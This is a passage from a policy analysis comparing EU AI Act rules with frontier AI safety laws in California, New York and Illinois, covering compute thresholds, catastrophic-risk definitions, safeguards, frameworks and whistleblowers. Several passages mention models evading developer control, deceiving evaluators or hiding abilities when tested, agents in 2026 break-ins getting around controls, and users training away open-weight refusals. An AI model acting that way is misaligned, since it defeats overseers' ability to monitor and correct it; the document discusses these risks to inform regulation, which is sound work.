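The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications use a third of the original model's training compute. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals with far less. Removing refusals could in principle still count as a significant change in systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third, so a company that removes safeguards with less compute can expect to stay outside the rules. The original provider then has to anticipate such changes before it releases the weights.

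According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the 10^26 operations in both states' laws include those used for later modifications as well as the original training run. The state laws have no equivalent of the one-third test. They cover a developer once it begins training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so a company can have duties before it has a product. Unlike California's law, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

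### Measured capability and designation in the EU

In the EU, compute creates only a presumption. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission may specify benchmarks for this test, but it gave low priority to criteria for systemic risk for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That article cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. For now, capability matters mainly when a provider contests its classification or the Commission designates a model.

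A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Providers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. A regulator can therefore learn of a model months before its release, while the provider can still change how it tests and secures the model.

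The provider may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with strong filters still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The filters count towards meeting these duties but do not remove them. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach in defining dual-use models. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid supervision by promising safeguards that nobody would then check.

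The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and market reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore qualify even if it was trained with little compute. The provider may ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, if it has new reasons.

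Designation covers a gap in the notification rules. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models already counts as posing systemic risk under the law, and its provider already has the duties that apply to such models. But the Commission says that only the compute tests trigger notification until it adopts further criteria. A provider could therefore have such a model without having to report it, and the Commission would need to find it.

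California considered a weaker form of this power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but only a new law could have extended coverage to them. CSIS calls this procedure slower but more democratic than the EU's. Legislators dropped it, so under the final law no official or agency can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

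### Revenue and training cost

Under the state laws, a covered developer's duties depend on its revenue. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that California's SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figure. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

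CSIS says California's law covers only companies that meet the revenue test, but the statute applies that test only to the heavier duties. Gluck shows that a smaller company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must still report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it releases the model. CSIS also gives the law's start date as January 2027, which is a year late.

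Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train a leading model and have no legal duty to write a safety framework. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer only in 2027. But it counts affiliates' revenue, so a large group cannot avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

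Training cost appears mostly in bills that failed or that legislators later amended. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined it with compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost at least $100 million, as well as distilled models (small models trained on a larger one's outputs) that cost at least $5 million. The final act dropped both cost tests and any mention of distillation.

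Michigan's HB 4668, which was still a bill in June 2026, has no compute threshold. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on models in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill is meant to cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose reported training cost was only $6 million, although the work that led to it cost much more. The $100 million test counts some of the spending on that earlier work.

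If a law covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, falling computing prices will eventually exempt some models above the compute threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend independent thresholds for cost and compute, which solves the problem if the law covers any model that exceeds either one.

### The open-source exemption

The EU exempts some providers of open-source models from having to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about either.

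To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission says a licence fails this test if it allows only research use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The provider also cannot charge for the model, including indirectly by offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements. The licence may still contain proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

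The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model published its weights, it would have all the duties of a closed model's provider, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. Because it could not monitor users or suspend accounts after release, it would have to filter the training data, show that the remaining risk was acceptable, or keep the weights private. California's law has no open-source exemption, but its threshold excludes far more open models than the EU's does.

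### Where compute fails as a measure

When computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed compute threshold, as critics of SB 1047 expected, while better training methods allow dangerous models to stay below it. Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, because lowering it would cover more ordinary models and raising it would miss more dangerous ones.

Distillation poses a difficulty because a small model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities without repeating its training. The Commission counts the computation used to generate the small model's training text, unless that text is public, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion tokens of private text, and a developer trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes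 8 × 10^23 operations. Training the small model takes another 6 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, even though the larger model is well above it.

Computation used to answer questions does not count as training. With models like OpenAI's o1, a customer who pays for more working time may get abilities that the developer did not see in shorter tests, while the model's training total and legal status stay the same. Because a compute threshold cannot account for these abilities, the developer would have to test the model with as much computation as a determined user could afford.

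Specialised models are excluded for a different reason. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The law he signed a year later also leaves them out. The best-developed argument for covering a specialised model concerns ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the developer's API, which includes safety filtering.

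Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They conclude that the EU's systemic-risk duties should apply to the model. These duties don't currently apply because the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, and the Commission's criterion requires output in language, images or video, while ESM3 produces proteins. The Commission's guidelines also give models of weather and physical systems as out-of-scope examples.

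The legal argument for designating ESM3 is plausible. The language criterion is only indicative, and under Recital 98 of the Act, models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training (learning from data without human labels) should count as general. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output for the Commission to consider, which would make little sense if models that use them could never qualify. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b) and revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. They also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

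Their evidence on compute is weaker. They say the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the general-purpose threshold. The formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. Their figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which nobody can download. If so, the smallest version, which is open and worries them most, would fail the compute criterion as well as the language one.

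The evidence of danger is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and did not test them in experiments. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Designation would come too late to restrict copies of the open model that people already have, so it would mainly affect the larger versions and future releases. A separate threshold for biological models would be simpler than interpreting "general" broadly enough to cover them. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations, which the largest ESM3 model would have exceeded.

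### Who can change the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis reported that in February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The official text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

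California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Gluck contrasts this with New York, which gave its regulator the power to make rules.

By CSIS's count in May, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have cut the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk from about 18 to three. The Commission would then have had to individually designate any dangerous model among the other 15 or so. With the threshold kept at 10^25, providers must instead either accept the duties or show that their models no longer match the most advanced ones.

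## How the harms a law names decide the safeguards it asks for

Once a model passes a law's threshold, the law determines which harms its developer must guard against. California, New York and Illinois cover harms that reach a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and list three things a model might do to cause them. The EU sets no casualty figure, but names four risks and requires the developer to look for others. The two approaches largely agree on biological weapons and differ most on hacking and persuasion.

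### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California statute. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

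- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Theft here includes theft by deception, so some fraud counts. The risk can arise while the developer is building, storing, using or deploying the model, so risks from stolen weights and from models used only internally also count. The casualty figure includes serious injuries, although the California Legislature's analysis of the bill mentions only deaths.

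Gluck found New York's definition of catastrophic risk identical to California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's definition as "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition in an earlier text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's almost word for word. A developer can therefore use one analysis of catastrophic risk in all three states.

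All three states exclude lawful federal government activity from the harms they cover, along with harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. A developer can therefore leave textbook chemistry unfiltered, but it cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. Without that condition, each new model release could expand the information the laws exclude.

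An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty figure at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly. Halving it probably changed few safeguards, because a developer can rarely tell in advance whether an attack would injure 60 people or 120. Other changes to the definition matter more. CSIS found that SB 53 was the first of the state measures to add loss of control, and that New York added it in the final amendment to the RAISE Act. Gluck notes that New York also dropped a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Developers must therefore now consider less likely disasters too.

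### The EU's four named risks and the open list

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) restates the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples that range from major accidents and discriminatory content to models that copy themselves.

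According to CSET, providers that sign the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and rights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, gives examples including privacy, mental health, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider then decides which of these risks are systemic for its model.

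For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable capability levels and describe the safeguards each level would require. For risks the provider identifies itself, it may use other criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. The link between harm and safeguard is therefore strongest for the four specified risks.

### From each harm to its safeguards

The last column of the table is based on how each harm would happen, because neither the state laws nor the Code assigns particular safeguards to particular harms. The Code gives a general list of examples, and SB 53 sets no particular standards, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

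| Harm | In the three states | In the EU Code | Safeguards that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing one | Significantly easier or more damaging attacks, and accidents | Data filtering, refusals, classifiers on inputs and outputs |
| Cyberattack | An attack without meaningful human oversight | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that the model enables | Tiered access, account monitoring |
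| Theft of weights | Covered if a listed disaster could follow | Covered if it could lead to a systemic risk | Encryption, access controls, physical security |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Monitoring, human oversight, limits on autonomy |
| Manipulation | Not named, though large-scale fraud may count | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Behaviour tests, monitoring for organised campaigns |

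A model helps with a biological weapon mainly by supplying information, which data filtering, refusals and classifiers can all withhold. The wording of the law affects how the developer tests for the danger. California's phrase "expert-level assistance" suggests comparing the model's answers with a specialist's. The EU Code's reference to lower barriers suggests testing how novices perform a task with and without the model. A model could help novices considerably without matching an expert, so it might need a classifier in the EU before it needed one in California. Signatories of the Code also recognise that safeguards should preserve useful biomedical abilities, which takes more technical effort than blocking the whole subject.

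Refusals work less well against hacking because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so knowing who is asking helps more. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users and expanding it gradually as monitoring shows how people use the model.

Whether an attack meets the state definition of a cyberattack depends on whether a person supervises it. If a criminal chooses the targets and approves every step, the attack falls outside the definition on a plain reading, whatever the damage. If the criminal sets a goal and leaves the model to pursue it, the attack is covered. A developer that followed this wording closely would concentrate on agents that run unattended. It might also rely on human approval as a safeguard, but that would not stop an attacker who gives the approval.

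Stealing a model's weights may not injure anyone, but it gives the thief a copy without filters or monitoring. The states require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The European Commission's text is more specific about the attackers, requiring providers to plan for insiders, including AI models, and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encryption and a register of every device that stores the weights. Providers decide whether to plan for attackers that could spend far more, such as a foreign intelligence service.

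The Code drops these security duties for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This is reasonable for theft, but it means the protection of less capable models depends on what other companies release.

The risk of losing control of a model calls for safeguards against the model itself. The developer has to monitor the model, make sure people can intervene, and limit the tools it can use without supervision. The Code's examples include making the model's written reasoning more transparent and preventing it from undermining other safeguards. They do not include a shutdown mechanism, even though the Code's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down. In the three states, a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The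 break-ins of 2026 began in developers' own tests, so a duty that started only at release would have come too late.

Persuasive messages, like phishing emails, are hard to filter. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. The Code highlights repeated exchanges and people who do not realise they are being influenced. A developer therefore has to test how its model behaves over long conversations, including whether it deceives people or exploits what it learns about them. Methods for doing this are still developing. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

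### Harms with no firm safeguard duty

The three states' definition excludes discrimination, invented facts, privacy violations and fake intimate images unless they lead to one of the listed disasters. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on harms such as bias and discrimination.

Another Illinois bill, HB 4705, shows how naming a further harm changes the duty. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. Under SB 315, which Illinois enacted, the framework only has to address catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply without writing anything about children.

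The EU's position is less clear because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and smaller models also produce discriminatory output and false claims, so a provider could argue that these harms are not systemic, however many people they affect. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to this result. They would instead consider the scale of the damage, whether it harms society collectively, whether it is reversible, and whether it can spread through connected systems. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance has long focused on interactions between institutions. A rule about single models can miss a failure that several widely used models share.

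They think the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, identifies systemic risk better. It lists categories of harm that very large platforms must address, including illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections and children.

In early 2025, MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* raised a related objection, that the draft only required signatories to "consider" risks to fundamental rights and gave them wide discretion to decide when election manipulation was serious enough to count. The final Code requires providers to use a list of such risks when looking for systemic risks, but they still decide which ones are systemic.

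The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced AI capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues decide whether a harm is the frontier developer's responsibility by its effect on society, while the chairs look at what the most advanced models add to it. The Act's wording favours the chairs' view, but the recital's mention of bias and disinformation gives the Commission some basis for asking a provider why it left them out.

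### Four ways to frame the problem

The harms legislators name depend partly on what they want the law to achieve. The table compares four common framings, and most of the laws combine several of them.

| Framing | Who is protected | From whom or what | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Users and others affected by the product | A provider that sells an unsafe model | Only models with acceptable risk reach the market |
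| National security | The country and its infrastructure | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals | Adversaries cannot steal or use dangerous capabilities |
| Transparency | The public and government officials | A developer that hides or misstates risks | Outsiders receive accurate information in time to act |
| Human control | Everyone, including the developer | The model itself | People can still direct, correct and stop the model |

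The EU relies mainly on product safety. Under the Code, a provider may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This gives safeguards a clear purpose, but much depends on who decides what is acceptable. The provider sets the criteria and must justify them.

US federal policy has emphasised national security. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A product safety regulator would have little reason to restrict access by nationality, because an American criminal could do as much damage with the same model. A national security approach also relies on the government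 as the protector, so it offers little to people who fear the government's own use of AI. The states' exclusion of lawful federal activity from their laws has the same effect.

California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature says it intends to create more transparency and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A developer could comply with a pure transparency law by honestly describing weak safeguards, but SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A detailed account of a model's defences may help someone defeat them, so SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets.

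The human control framing appears in the loss-of-control provisions of both the state laws and the Code. It requires safeguards even if the developer is honest, the users mean well and no foreign government is involved. It is hard to verify that these safeguards work because models can recognise tests, so the Code requires evaluators to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them or hiding its abilities.

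### One model under the state and EU definitions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It keeps the weights private and sells access in the EU and the three states. Tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. In long conversations, it also changes more people's minds than professional campaigners do. It has no unusual skill in biology and usually follows instructions.

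The model is above every compute threshold, and the company is above the states' revenue threshold. The table shows how the definitions would apply to four possible events.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct the model step by step in a large attack on hospitals | Probably outside, because people supervise it | Cyber offence |
| An unattended agent attacks the same hospitals | Inside, if it could cause enough casualties or damage | Cyber offence, and possibly loss of control |
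| A political group uses the model to deceive millions of voters | Outside | Harmful manipulation |
| An unattended agent defrauds thousands of people | Inside only if losses could exceed $1 billion in a single incident | Possibly harmful manipulation |

The fraud case depends on whether thousands of separate deceptions by one agent count as a single incident, which the statutory definition does not settle. If they do, the developer could be required to consider persuasion under a state law that never mentions it.

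In the three states, the developer would have to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and an account of how it applies safeguards. The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, but the harms it names point to these:

- limits on what hacking agents can do unattended
- monitoring that can detect an agent attacking real systems or evading control
- security for the unreleased weights
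- controls on the company's own use of the model

The developer could leave out political persuasion entirely. It would also have little legal reason to vet customers who plan to direct every step of a hack themselves, though its general monitoring might catch some of them.

If it signed the EU Code, the same developer would need safeguards against all the dangers above and would also have to deal with human-directed hacking and manipulation. Suitable measures would include:

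- access to the strongest hacking functions only for vetted users
- account monitoring for attacks that people direct
- tests of deception and persuasion over long conversations
- restrictions on mass political messaging, or detection of coordinated accounts, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk

The developer would also have to assess the model for CBRN risks, even though it expected to find little. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires specific tests, so developers there have more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check an ability they think is weak.

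### Everyday harms below the threshold

Critics of high casualty thresholds can point to harms that fall below them. If a chatbot contributed to serious injuries to 60 people in 60 unrelated conversations, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but no single incident would. A fraud that took $900 from each of a million people would cost $900 million, which is also below the threshold for financial damage. Smaller harms like these are already happening, but nobody has yet documented an AI-assisted disaster on the scale these laws describe.

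Expert assessments have also narrowed. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They intended it to complement other assessments of those subjects, including one by a United Nations panel. A legislature that relied on the 2026 report alone would be well informed about severe risks but would learn little about many everyday harms.

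Safeguards against disasters also prevent some smaller harms, which partly answers the critics. The states' definition concerns a foreseeable risk, so a developer has to act before anyone is hurt. A classifier that blocks expert help with a nerve agent would also block that help for someone plotting to poison three people. Securing a model's weights also keeps out thieves regardless of what they plan to do. But neither measure would prevent biased answers or fake intimate images, and the state frontier laws don't require developers to add safeguards that would.

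Defenders of narrow laws also argue that they are easier to enforce. An official can check whether a framework addresses three listed kinds of conduct, but whether a developer has done enough to protect "society as a whole" is much more open to dispute. Narrow laws may also be easier to pass. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. SB 1047, one of the failures, had a lower damage threshold of $500 million and also covered other grave harm to public safety.

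The enforcement argument is strong for the short list of conduct but weaker for the casualty figure. Officials cannot observe the probability of a disaster that has not happened, and they may have to argue about whether a risk was "material" or human oversight "meaningful". Legislators could keep the short list but lower the figure or count related incidents together. The law would then cover more everyday fraud and injury without requiring officials to enforce a duty to society in general.

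California already uses a lower threshold for incident reports. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a single death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control. It also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The Code's threshold is lower still. Providers must report serious harm to one person's physical or mental health, and serious cybersecurity breaches even if they injure nobody.

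The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 caused no known injuries and no known damage near $1 billion, so in California it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Code, a serious breach of another company's servers would qualify.

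## Laws that make developers write and follow their own safety framework

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but let them choose the safeguards in it. Legislators settled on this design after a stricter bill failed in California in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting the first training run. Outside assessors would have audited the developer every year. According to Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025), the bill would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. The maximum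 fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Several of these duties did not depend on what the developer had promised. A company with no way to shut down its model would have broken the law even if its safety documents never mentioned shutdown.

Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The bill's opponents included Martin Casado, a partner at a16z; Ben Brooks, a researcher at Harvard; and Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Tran reports that all three later praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic.

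Governor Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it would place a blanket restriction on every application of frontier AI and did not suit the pace of technical change. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the trade association CCIA, says he was concerned that the bill was "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based". In his veto statement, he called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

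These reasons only partly explain the law he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies to a model regardless of its use. The biggest change was that it requires less of developers, so how demanding the duties were probably mattered at least as much as how broadly they applied.

### From the California report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, for recommendations. The group released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. In *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, Swift (2025) counted eight principles in the report, including more openness about how developers design and train models, and independent assessment of potential harms. The group found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development.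 It did not draft a bill, and the law firm Farella Braun + Martel called its report a roadmap that favours verification over blind trust and flexibility over rigidity.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the group's leaders as writing that evidence had grown since their March draft on the dangers of loss of control and of models helping novices with CBRN weapons.

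Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the recommendations, but did not bring back SB 1047's shutdown mechanism, duties before training or annual audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against even the lighter bill, warning of duplicate reporting. Tran found that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. In a July 2025 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that bills in New York and Michigan had also moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

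The leading companies already published frameworks, but the legislature found that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", according to the findings reproduced in AGORA. Tran's example is xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing. SB 53 was therefore meant to bring such companies up to the others' level and stop the others from slipping back.

### What SB 53 requires

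A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
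5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing unreleased weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. On a plain reading, the fifth item requires a company to explain its approach to using outside testers, but not to hire any. A company that seldom uses them could say so. The second item requires thresholds but does not specify what they must be.

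The developer must post the framework prominently on its website, review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it does not have to give advance notice. So a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. If someone complained, a court might have to decide which version bound the company on the day of release.

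Developers may redact what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The act gives no agency a standing right to read that text, so officials would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to obtain it.

A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way for the public to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. The statute requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy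 Forum describes them as required from all frontier developers. A developer can include all of this information in the system card or model card it already publishes.

The summaries connect the framework to a particular model. A company may promise in its framework, in general terms, to test for biological risk, but when it releases a model it has to report how that model did. The statute sets no minimum level of detail, so one company might publish scores while another writes only that the risk was low.

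A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A model used only inside the company does not require a public report, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that misled the public would break the law but face no fine under it.

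A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek. This penalty is the main difference from the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which nobody could enforce.

### Employees who report a breach

SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, because usually only a company's staff know whether it did what it publicly promised. Tran traces support for this protection to May 2024, when OpenAI faced criticism for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising the company.

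The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Failing to follow the framework is a violation of the act, so an employee can report a breach without showing that it endangered anyone.

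A large developer must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel, send the employee monthly updates, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses does not receive that report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

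SB 53's whistleblower section defines a covered employee narrowly. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague skipped a required test may not count as "responsible for" the risk. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The section also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

### What New York and Illinois changed

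Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment was signed in March 2026, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendment removed that ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced the "safety and security protocol" with a more detailed framework like California's.

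The remaining differences from California are small, except possibly that New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" the ten matters instead of how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks this change may have no practical effect, or may modestly signal that the state expects working procedures. New York's law has no whistleblower section. It requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts with the Department of Financial Services before operating a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the programme's costs.

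The department's power to make rules may be the one exception. The department can consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York might require more detail from developers without a new statute.

Illinois's main addition in SB 315 is the independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a bar on local AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* shows that Illinois kept California's encouragement to match industry best practice, which New York dropped. A version of the bill from before final passage, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires companies to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form so that outsiders can check claims more easily. The framework duty in that version starts only in 2028. Latham & Watkins notes that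 the enacted law also delays some duties until 2028.

### The logic of "trust but verify"

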